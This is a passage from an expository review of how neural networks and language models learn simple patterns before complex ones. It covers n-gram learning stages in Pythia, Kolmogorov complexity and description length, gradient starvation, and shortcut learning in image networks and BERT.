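Belrose and colleagues reversed this design by training on real data and testing on imitations. For text they used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies of each model throughout training. They counted the unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from the counts. Unigram text is a random string of tokens in their usual proportions. In bigram text, each token plausibly follows the one before it, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

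A perfect bigram model makes the best possible predictions on bigram text. A model that has begun to use longer patterns should do worse, because this text lacks them. If language models pass through a bigram stage, their loss on bigram text should first fall and then rise during training.

The loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between about steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. It reached the low point for unigram text first. Training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. The loss on trigram and four-gram text never rose, although on trigram text it levelled off at around the same time. The evidence of a temporary stage is therefore clearest for single tokens and pairs.

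After step 1,000, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the text it has already read. Such a model can learn to predict bigram text after reading several hundred tokens of it. In the largest Pythia model, the loss early in training was about the same at every position in a sequence, but later in training it fell as the sequence went on. This evidence is correlational and comes from six saved copies of one model. If the explanation is right, the second fall is little evidence about ordinary prose, where the preceding text would not favor a return to bigram predictions.

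### Dependencies among many words

Counting longer runs of tokens soon becomes impractical, because each added token multiplies the number of possible runs by the size of the vocabulary. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, therefore used a neural network to build their imitations, which they call clones. They classified text by the interactions among its tokens. A third-order interaction is a dependence among three tokens, wherever they appear, that no combination of pairwise dependences can reproduce. For example, knowing any two of three bits gives no information about the parity of all three.

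The cloning network was a simplified transformer whose attention weights depended on token positions but not on the tokens themselves, with a squaring operation between layers. Rende and colleagues show that *n* such layers can capture interactions up to order $2^{n-1}+1$, so two layers reach order 3, four reach order 9 and six reach order 33. They trained these networks on real text and sampled new text from them. A third-order clone of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, includes the words "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

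They then trained an ordinary transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on clones of that collection. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the clones. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the low-order clones but was still improving on the high-order one. On TinyStories, the loss on the third-order clone barely changed after 10,000 steps, and the loss on the ninth-order clone levelled off after 30,000. The loss on the 33rd-order clone was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps.

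That transformer filled in hidden words using the text on both sides, which a base model cannot do. Rende and colleagues therefore repeated the TinyStories test with a small model trained to predict the next token. Its loss on low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while loss on higher-order clones fell throughout training. They caution that their sampling method may have left unintended correlations in the clones. Even so, the results extend the learning order well beyond pairs of neighbouring words. Because interactions can span any distance, the results also suggest that the number of words involved matters as well as the distance between them.

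### What remains of the early stages

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how 1,418 saved models predicted words in real sentences that were absent from the training data. These included transformers with up to 12 billion parameters and small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. As training went on, the models' log probabilities correlated most strongly first with unigram frequencies, then with bigram frequencies, and so on up to runs of five words. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already found the unigram and bigram stages in a smaller set of models.

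Michaelov and colleagues then modelled each log probability as a weighted sum of the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. This sum explained the most variation early in training, when it reached 86 to 98%, depending on the model. After the first steps of training it never explained less than half. The weight on overall frequency fell from its early peak but stayed above zero, and it fell less in smaller models. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models give common words too much probability relative to the five-word counts.

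However, those counts are poor estimates of the true probabilities, because most five-word runs are rare and their counts are noisy. Even a perfect model's predictions would therefore probably show some extra weight on overall frequency. The comparison between model sizes is more convincing. On the same words and counts, smaller models depend more on overall frequency and predict text less well, so at least part of their extra dependence is probably a flattening of their predictions towards each word's overall frequency.

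The early statistics are also visible inside trained models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions when all other weights, apart from a few basic components, are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights gave token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model. These subnetworks were still present at the end of training. Removing them badly damaged the model's predictions, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

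A bigram subnetwork is not in itself a sign of error, because even a perfect model needs to know which words tend to follow which. Another of Chang and Bergen's experiments is more relevant to underfitting. They searched for the small sets of weights that best reproduced the whole model's predictions. When they allowed very few weights, the result resembled a bigram model more than it resembled the original. Bigram predictions seem to be the best use of very few weights, even when the goal is to copy a more sophisticated model.

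### Skills and their components

Models may also learn some patterns late because they must learn others first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, propose that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning composite skills after their components. They tested this "implicit curriculum" with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tracked models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to a trillion tokens of training.

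Models reached 80% accuracy on tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Copying emerged early, while multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning emerged late. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three.

The agreement depended on how Liu and colleagues defined learning. It dropped substantially when they counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, since a weak model can do that while still performing poorly. Some tasks, mostly ones that required reversing a word, usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout. The experiment shows a reproducible order, but it does not isolate simplicity as the cause, because a composite task is more complicated than its components but also depends on them and is probably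 rarer in text.

### Simple patterns or common ones

In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the more general possibility that networks simply learn what occurs often. If so, the apparent preference for simple patterns would come from the world, or from how people collect data, because common patterns tend to have simple descriptions. They do not test this.

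In text the doubt is hard to dismiss, because a run of words can never be more common than a shorter run it contains. Every occurrence of "salt and pepper" is also an occurrence of "and pepper". Frequency by itself also speeds up learning. In the kernel calculation given earlier, a repeated example updates the weights each time it appears. A network that treated every context as unrelated to every other would have no preference for smooth functions, but its error on a context that appeared ten times as often would still shrink ten times as fast, so it would also learn common runs before rare ones.

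To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs data in which the simpler patterns are not also the more frequent ones. An artificial corpus could contain two rules that each fully determine the next token. One rule depends only on the previous token and applies at 1% of positions. The other depends on a combination of four earlier tokens and applies at 10%. If frequency alone sets the order, the network should learn the four-token rule first. If it learns the one-token rule first, simplicity must have outweighed a tenfold difference in frequency. The experimenter could repeat the test with other frequencies to measure how much more common a complicated rule must be for a network to learn it as early as a simple one.

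*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a similar experiment that varied both the frequency and the complexity of tasks. Predicting the order in which a network learned the tasks required both factors. Frequency alone was not enough, because a network could learn a common task after a rarer one if the common task was more complex.

Two results described earlier also count against a pure frequency explanation, at least for numerical functions. Rahaman and colleagues' networks fitted slow waves first even though every wave was present at every training point, and Hong and colleagues removed this order by changing the activation function. None of the work described here includes an equally clean test on natural text. Michaelov and colleagues' results suggest that the main cause is the data or the prediction task itself, since three different architectures went through the same stages.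 From step 80 onwards, the predictions of their parallel-trained models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. But all of these models learned by gradient descent, which may have given them a shared bias.

The two explanations, frequency and simplicity, predict the same errors on most text because rare patterns are usually complicated too. They differ on patterns that are rare but simple, such as "Faso" after "Burkina", and on patterns that are common but complicated, such as closing the right number of brackets in code. A base model should have more trouble with "Faso" if its errors depend on frequency, and more trouble with the brackets if they depend on simplicity.

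### When late learning leaves an error

By itself, the order of learning in the kernel formula leaves no lasting error. For three regularities whose errors shrink at rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.001, the formula gives:

| Rate | Error left at time 50 | Error left at time 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | almost none |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0.005% |

The order is the same in both columns, but only the shorter run leaves a substantial error. To predict what a finished model underfits, we need to know both the order in which it learns patterns and what stops it from learning the rest.

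The length of training is one limit on what a model learns. When Rende and colleagues stopped training on TinyStories, the model was still improving on the 33rd-order clone but no longer on the third-order one. Any gains from further training would therefore have come mostly from high-order interactions. Here the order of learning does predict the remaining error, because the model had not fully captured the patterns it was still learning.

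A limited corpus has a similar effect, however long training lasts. In a sample of *P* examples, unrelated words show accidental correlations of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, and a real correlation weaker than that is hard to detect. If the correlation between two words is inversely proportional to the distance between them, the greatest detectable distance grows like $\sqrt{P}$, so doubling that distance takes four times as much text. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) derives a relationship of this kind between how fast correlations decay and how much context a model can use after training on a finite corpus, and confirms it on two collections of text.

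Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, also measure how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From this and the decay of correlations, they predict how quickly the loss falls as the training corpus grows, without fitting any parameters. The predictions closely match results from two styles of transformer trained on TinyStories and WikiText. This is the best quantitative link between late learning and remaining error, but it isn't evidence of a simplicity bias, because a learner with no preference for simple functions would also struggle to distinguish a weak but real correlation from sampling noise.

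A model's errors can be permanent if it lacks the capacity to learn the patterns that would correct them. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, networks with *N* neurons had roughly the loss expected if each network had learned the *N* most useful features, where usefulness depends on frequency and complexity. The less useful features stay unlearned. Chang and Bergen's heavily pruned networks and Michaelov and colleagues' smaller models fit this account, since both stayed closer to low-order statistics.

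But a small model can lose what it learned early. In the smaller Pythia models, the loss on bigram text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displaced the early n-gram features, while larger models had enough capacity to keep both. If so, a model that learns a pattern early won't necessarily have a small error on it at the end of training.

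How well a model learns a regularity also depends on how much that regularity reduces the loss. A rule that lowers the loss by one nat at one token in a million lowers the average loss by a millionth of a nat. Each Pythia training step used about two million tokens, so such a rule would apply about twice per step, while millions of other tokens pushed the weights in other directions. With unlimited time and capacity, the model would still learn the rule. Under realistic limits, a rule with such a small gain is among the first that the model fails to learn. A regularity with a large gain can be learned late and still be learned well, as in-context learning was in the larger Pythia models.

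A model that misses a high-order regularity for any of these reasons still has to assign a probability to every token, and it does so using the low-order statistics it has already learned. Its predictions will therefore probably lean towards common words and familiar short phrases, even in contexts where a more complicated cue should have made other words more likely.

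## Kolmogorov complexity as a model of what networks prefer

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of an object's shortest description. It is a more general measure of simplicity than sensitivity, which applies to functions on strings, or frequency, which applies to waves, because it covers anything a computer can produce, including a text, a function or a rule for predicting the next token. If networks are biased toward short descriptions, a base model should learn rules that can be stated briefly and leave out exceptions that take many words to describe and seldom matter.

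### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since no program can do much better than listing the flips. Most strings can't be compressed much, since at most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

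A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the machine that runs the program. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that this dependence fades for very complex strings. One machine can run another's programs through an interpreter whose length is the same for every string, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. But the constant can be large. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, which of two 400-bit rules is simpler may depend on the machine.

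In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of this field, used program length to weigh hypotheses. He gave a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin $\ell$ times. If a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8, one hypothesis is that each number doubles the last, so 16 comes next. Another is the formula $(n^3+5n+6)/6$, starting from $n=0$, which gives the same four numbers and then 15. If the doubling rule takes 20 bits to state and the formula takes 35, Solomonoff's method favours 16 over 15 by $2^{15}$, or about 33,000 to one. When a hypothesis gives only probabilities, the method multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to the data, so enough evidence can overcome any difference in length.

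### Why random weights give simple functions

A neural network may weigh hypotheses in a similar way without being programmed to, because many more settings of its weights produce simple functions than complex ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which is the rule that turns each setting of the weights into the function the network computes.

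Dingle and colleagues had derived a result that covers such maps. Suppose someone feeds random inputs into a map, and one output appears with probability 1/1,024. A computer that knows the map can run through every possible input and list all the outputs with their probabilities. It can then assign a codeword to each output, with shorter codewords for more probable outputs. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about 11 bits. If the map itself is simple to describe, that codeword is nearly all the computer needs to reproduce the output, so the output cannot have a high complexity. Turned round, the argument implies that complex outputs must be improbable:

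$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

Here $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on the output. The map must have a short description, far more inputs than outputs, and many possible outputs. It must also be nonlinear and must not produce many outputs that look random but are not, such as the digits of π.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several systems. They estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in a string. In a model of RNA folding, half of all 55-unit sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures, and more complex structures were less probable, roughly as predicted. The bound also worked for a model of the daily biological clock, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plants.

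The preference for simple outputs was absent in a map that multiplies the input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and keeps only the signs. Some outputs were as dominant as in the RNA map, but the most frequent ones were no simpler than the rest. Describing the map means listing all 1,024 random entries, so it does not meet the first condition. When Dingle and colleagues instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one simple row, the preference for simple outputs returned.

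This failure matters for language models because training stores a great deal of information from the corpus in the weights, so the map from prompts to text is not simple. The bound applies to the earlier map, from random weights to functions, and does not guarantee that a trained model will write simple text.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that every simple output is common. Input–output maps with many simple but rare outputs are easy to find, and *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) traces such outputs to unusually simple inputs. By analogy, a function could have a short description and still require weights so regular that a random draw would almost never produce them. Parity is probably an example. A one-line program computes it, but Kövér and colleagues proved that the transformers that compute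 it at all input lengths have zero volume in weight space. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) notes that there is still no full account of which systems obey the bound.

### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. In 100 million random draws of the weights, many functions appeared repeatedly, although even one repeat would be practically impossible if every function were equally likely. The most frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. A larger image network with random weights showed a similar pattern when it labelled 1,000 photographs.

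Valle Pérez and colleagues extend their argument from random weights to trained ones by assuming that training is about equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data. They present evidence for this assumption but no proof.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, later varied the strength of the bias in ten-layer networks with tanh activations, using the same seven-bit functions. They weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

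The weaker bias was still strong. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. However, the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so complex functions can be more likely in total even though each one is less likely. The weaker bias did not cancel this growth. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function shrank like $2^{-K}$, which almost exactly cancelled the growth, so every level of complexity was about equally likely.

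The most useful finding for predicting underfitting is that the strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the true one, even though it fitted all its training examples, while the weakly biased network usually learned a more complex one. The direction of the error on unseen inputs therefore depended on the strength of the bias. Ordinary ReLU networks have a bias similar to the strong one. Mingard and colleagues add that large models such as GPT-4 probably owe much of their ability to other biases, which come from the training method.

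### Number sequences in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for the same preference in language models. They built number sequences from addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the expression $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it, then measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave to sequences of 30 digits. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, as it does under Solomonoff's weighting. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller ones did.

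This preference may accurately reflect human text. People write out square numbers far more often than the values of an expression with seven operations, so a perfect model of human text would also favour the simple sequences. To show that GPT-3 favours them too strongly, we would need to know how often each sequence occurs in text.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random weights, which had no corpus to imitate. These models generated short repeating patterns of bits more often than chance would. On strings of 100 bits, the average complexities were:

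| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bits | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest size | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, chance can't plausibly explain the difference between untrained models and random bits, but the difference is tiny. For the smallest model, the random starting weights account for about 1% of the total drop from 98.36 to 60.81. The rest appeared during training, on text that is itself highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of Amazon reviews, which an ordinary compression program reduced to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same program reduced it only to 837 megabytes. The trained models' preference may therefore come mostly from the corpus.

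Later work has used description length to predict which patterns a network will learn from a given amount of data.

### When an exception pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to send the training data in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts, a description of a model and then the data encoded with that model's predictions. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected total is

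$$L(p) + N \times (\text{average loss of } p \text{ in bits})$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description. This two-part code is Solomonoff's weighting after taking logarithms: multiplying a weight of $2^{-L(p)}$ by the probability of the data becomes adding the two lengths. Every model must pay the entropy of the data, so a longer description is worth its cost only if it lowers the KL divergence enough.

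Suppose a rule has an exception that takes 400 bits to state. Adding the exception to the model raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.8 wherever the exception applies, which saves 2 bits per occurrence. Including it therefore shortens the total description only if it occurs more than 200 times. The best compressor leaves it out at 150 occurrences, where it would save only 300 bits, and includes it at 1,000, where it saves 2,000.

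Now add a cruder version of the exception that takes 100 bits and raises the probability only to 0.4, a saving of 1 bit each time. It pays after 100 occurrences. The full version costs 300 bits more and saves 1 further bit per occurrence, so it becomes the better choice only after 300:

| Occurrences | Best choice | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | no exception | 0.2 |
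| 100 to 300 | crude version | 0.4 |
| More than 300 | full version | 0.8 |

Flattening occurs in the middle range, where the model has learned that something unusual happens but underestimates how strongly. A lack of examples causes this, and training longer on the same text would not remove the flattening.

The two-part code also accounts for both frequency and simplicity, which the previous section treated as rival explanations of learning order. The phrase "Burkina Faso" is rare, but the rule that "Faso" follows "Burkina" is short and saves many bits each time, so including it should shorten the total code after a handful of occurrences. Closing the right number of brackets takes a longer rule, but the rule applies very often in source code. A compressor omits the regularities that are both rare and long to state, or that save very few bits.

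Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small images of handwritten digits. Networks had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5, and the experimenters added other clues to the label. In one set-up, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. In another, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, while colour combined with a watermark at the edge of the image predicted it perfectly. Using the watermark required memorising arbitrary patterns, in some cases a hundred or more. Networks relied on shape until they had enough images to switch to the watermark and colour, and the switch took more images when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt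 switch, but the networks changed gradually.

That agreement is impressive, but the test is partly circular. Nobody can directly compute the length of a network's shortest description, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on growing amounts of data with only one clue available and adding up the extra loss before convergence. A "simple" clue is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each clue separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. It is weaker evidence that description length matters when measured in a language independent of the network.

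The method requires training a network from scratch many times, so the experiments used networks with two hidden layers. They provide no such estimate for the regularities of English, but an ideal compressor would probably omit little from a large corpus. An exception that applies once in five billion tokens still occurs 200 times in a trillion. If a large base model misses regularities much more common than that, the likelier causes are limited capacity, limited training time or a description that is much longer for a transformer than we would expect.

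### Random digits

A thousand random digits have a complexity of about 3,300 bits, since each digit carries 3.32 bits and no program can shorten the list by much. A language model with a simplicity bias need not handle random text badly, though, because it predicts a distribution, and one that gives each digit probability 0.1 is about as simple as a distribution can be. Dingle and colleagues mention the general principle that a set can be far simpler than its typical member. For example, a very short program can print every thousand-digit string, although most of those strings have no short program of their own.

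In the two-part code, the rule "each digit has probability 0.1" takes a few bits to state, and each digit then takes 3.32 bits to encode. Any rule that favours some digits takes more bits to state and doesn't shorten the encoding of the digits. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of this for random labels, showing that, with near certainty, no classifier that is short compared with the dataset can do appreciably better than guessing. A model can still match guessing, which is the best possible result on random digits.

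So the prediction depends on what the bias applies to. A bias towards simple prediction rules favours even probabilities for random digits, whereas a bias towards simple strings, like the slight one in untrained GPT-2, favours digits that repeat or follow a pattern. Measurements of how models generate random digits and coin flips, described later, can help distinguish the two biases.

A rule must also include the conditions under which it applies. Digits in a lottery number are uniformly distributed, but prices often end in 9. A model that has not learned to tell the two contexts apart would put too many 9s in lottery numbers, even though each distribution is simple by itself.

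The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them. If that program takes 1,000 bits, a two-part code that uses it is shorter than a list of the digits once there are more than about 300. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the program's length and ignores how long it runs. A transformer, however, does a bounded amount of computation per token, and distant digits of π take a great deal, so it can't keep computing them indefinitely. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this limit rules out many algorithms with short descriptions.

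### Short programs that transformers do not learn

No method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and print it, and no general procedure can determine that. Researchers therefore use substitutes, which do not always agree. The string 10101010 has the highest possible entropy, because 0s and 1s are equally common, but a low Lempel–Ziv complexity, because it repeats. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures, including two based on sensitivity, and found that they correlated but detected different regularities. Their networks even generalised on some functions with the maximum Lempel–Ziv complexity, although not on truly random ones, so the functions evidently had some structure that this measure misses.

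Program length and sensitivity disagree more about parity, which has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity. Transformers have difficulty learning parity on long inputs, which is evidence against the idea that they prefer functions with short programs in any ordinary programming language. One could reply that parity takes a long program in a transformer's own "language". But then the prediction depends on the additive constant for switching languages, which theorists ignore for very long strings, and we need to know the transformer's language before we can predict anything.

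Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights, so that they could count the rules and layers each solution requires. They compared two programs for parity. The first moves along the string one position per layer and flips a bit whenever it reaches a 1. It has 7 rules and works at any length, given enough layers. The second adds up all the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd. It needs 31 rules to cover strings of up to 20 bits, and it fails when a string has more 1s than any in training.

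Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Some of the transformers reused the same weights in every layer and had enough layers to run the 7-rule program, but all of them behaved like the 31-rule program. They handled some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than any in training. A preference for fewer rules would have led to the 7-rule program. The results fit a preference for fewer layers, meaning fewer sequential steps. On SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the transformers also failed to learn a step-by-step program that generalises, even with 256 layers in each half of the network.

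Similar behaviour doesn't prove that the trained transformers contained the 31-rule program. ALTA also can't represent probabilistic predictions, which are the only kind a base model makes. But if base models share this preference, they should learn arithmetic and counting as many separate cases that each take few steps, even where one general procedure would be shorter to write down. Their accuracy should fall sharply on totals and counts beyond the range common in the corpus, no matter how regular the underlying rule is.

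## When a simple cue displaces a complex one

In the kernel formula, a network still learns the slower patterns eventually, because the error on each pattern keeps shrinking at its own rate. This assumes that each pattern has its own error. When two cues predict the same thing, a network that has learned the simple one may have almost no error left from which to learn the complex one.

### How one cue starves another

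When a network is trained with cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct answer's logit has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability the network gives that answer. The magnitude is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99, regardless of which cue raised the probability.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers by adding up evidence from two cues that always point to the right one. The simple cue arrives as a signal of strength $a$ and the complex cue as a signal of strength $b$. Their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at zero. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, then

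$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a w_1 + b w_2)}}, \qquad \frac{dw_1}{dt} = a(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = b(1-p)$$

Both weights almost stop growing as $p$ nears 1, and the simple cue contributes $a^2/b^2$ times as much to the total as the complex one. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, that is a hundred times as much. A probability of 0.99 requires a total of about 4.6, of which the complex cue supplies about 0.05. Longer training raises both contributions but doesn't change their ratio. Without the simple cue, the model would still have reached 0.99 using the complex cue, but in about a hundred times as long.

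*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from frequency to strength. It proves that, in a two-class task in the lazy regime, strengthening the stronger of two slightly coupled features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

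In an experiment in the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in the plane. When a narrow gap allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. After a slight shift in the data closed the gap, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not produce the curved boundary while the gap was open.

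### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images in which an easy cue and a hard one always indicate the same class. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image, so that the replaced half no longer indicated the class.

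Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying on the digit alone. Their accuracy fell to chance with random digits and did not change with random photographs. The photographs were also a good cue, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on photographs alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and measured accuracies of about 48% with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs.

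Shah and colleagues also made artificial data and measured each cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using only that cue. Networks relied entirely on a cue that needed one piece, even when 249 more complex cues were just as accurate.

In another experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while every complex cue was always right. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but those trained with it ignored the complex cues and reached about 95%. A simple cue can therefore displace more reliable ones. On the training examples, the networks trained with the simple cue scored between 98% and almost 100%, more than that cue alone allows. They had probably memorised most of the exceptions, which would have removed the remaining error without using the complex cues.

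Several standard remedies failed, including penalties on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Combining several independently trained networks also failed because each one relied on the same simple cue. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, led networks to combine several simple cues, but they still ignored the complex ones.

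Starvation may not be the whole explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a calculation by Chiang and colleagues for one of these artificial tasks. They found that the simple solution fills about a million times as much weight space as the complex one, so a random search would also favour it, as in the earlier argument about random weights. Either way, the simple cue can displace the complex one only if the model can fit the training data with the simple cue alone, perhaps by memorising some exceptions.

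### Information that the output does not use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with digits and photographs on a four-layer network. As in the original result, exchanging the digits between the classes produced nearly 100% errors, and exchanging the photographs changed nothing. Yunis then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's hidden activations, to tell cars from trucks. Using the combined activations of five networks, the probe was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

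So the hidden layers did carry some information about the photographs. But 65.1% is far below GoogLeNet's 95.4%, and Yunis warns that the 65.1% is probably too high because the probe was so large. Even a network with random weights passes on part of its input, so some of this information may not come from training.

The five networks came from early rounds of a procedure that repeatedly retrains a network while blocking the directions it previously used most. The probe's accuracy was only 69.3% for networks from late rounds, whose outputs depended heavily on the photographs. The probe therefore barely distinguishes networks that use the photographs from those that do not.

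Shah and colleagues measured whether the output depends on a cue, and Yunis's probe measured whether the cue can be recovered from the hidden layers. Both results can be true of the same network. Shah and colleagues' measurement is more useful for predicting what a base model underfits, because an unused cue doesn't affect the next-token distribution.

### Word overlap in place of grammar

Language models have shown the same gap between having information and using it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking whether every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the same shortcut wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge"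 also implies "The actor paid the judge".

MNLI, a standard training set for the task, contains 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. A second shortcut, based on words such as "not", could handle 133 of the 261, because they have a negation only in the first sentence. The other 128 are less than 6% of the examples with full overlap, which is close to the failure rate of Shah and colleagues' noisy cue.

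McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. One of the four, BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, scored 0% on sentences with subject and object exchanged, even though other researchers had found that it handles subject–verb agreement well. Training the models on additional examples that contradict the shortcuts reduced the errors.

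Training on more varied text before any such task may also help. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) gave versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, tasks they could solve using either a surface feature or a grammatical one. Versions trained on more text relied more on the grammatical feature. The paper concludes that the extra text mainly taught the models which features matter, rather than how to represent them.

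### Competing strategies in a masked model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed BERT models as they learned to fill in hidden words. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Parts of the attention mechanism began to focus on grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, and soon afterwards the models became much better at recognising grammatical sentences.

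To test whether the grammar depended on this syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues penalised it during training:

| Penalty on syntactic attention | Loss after 100,000 steps | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| First 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

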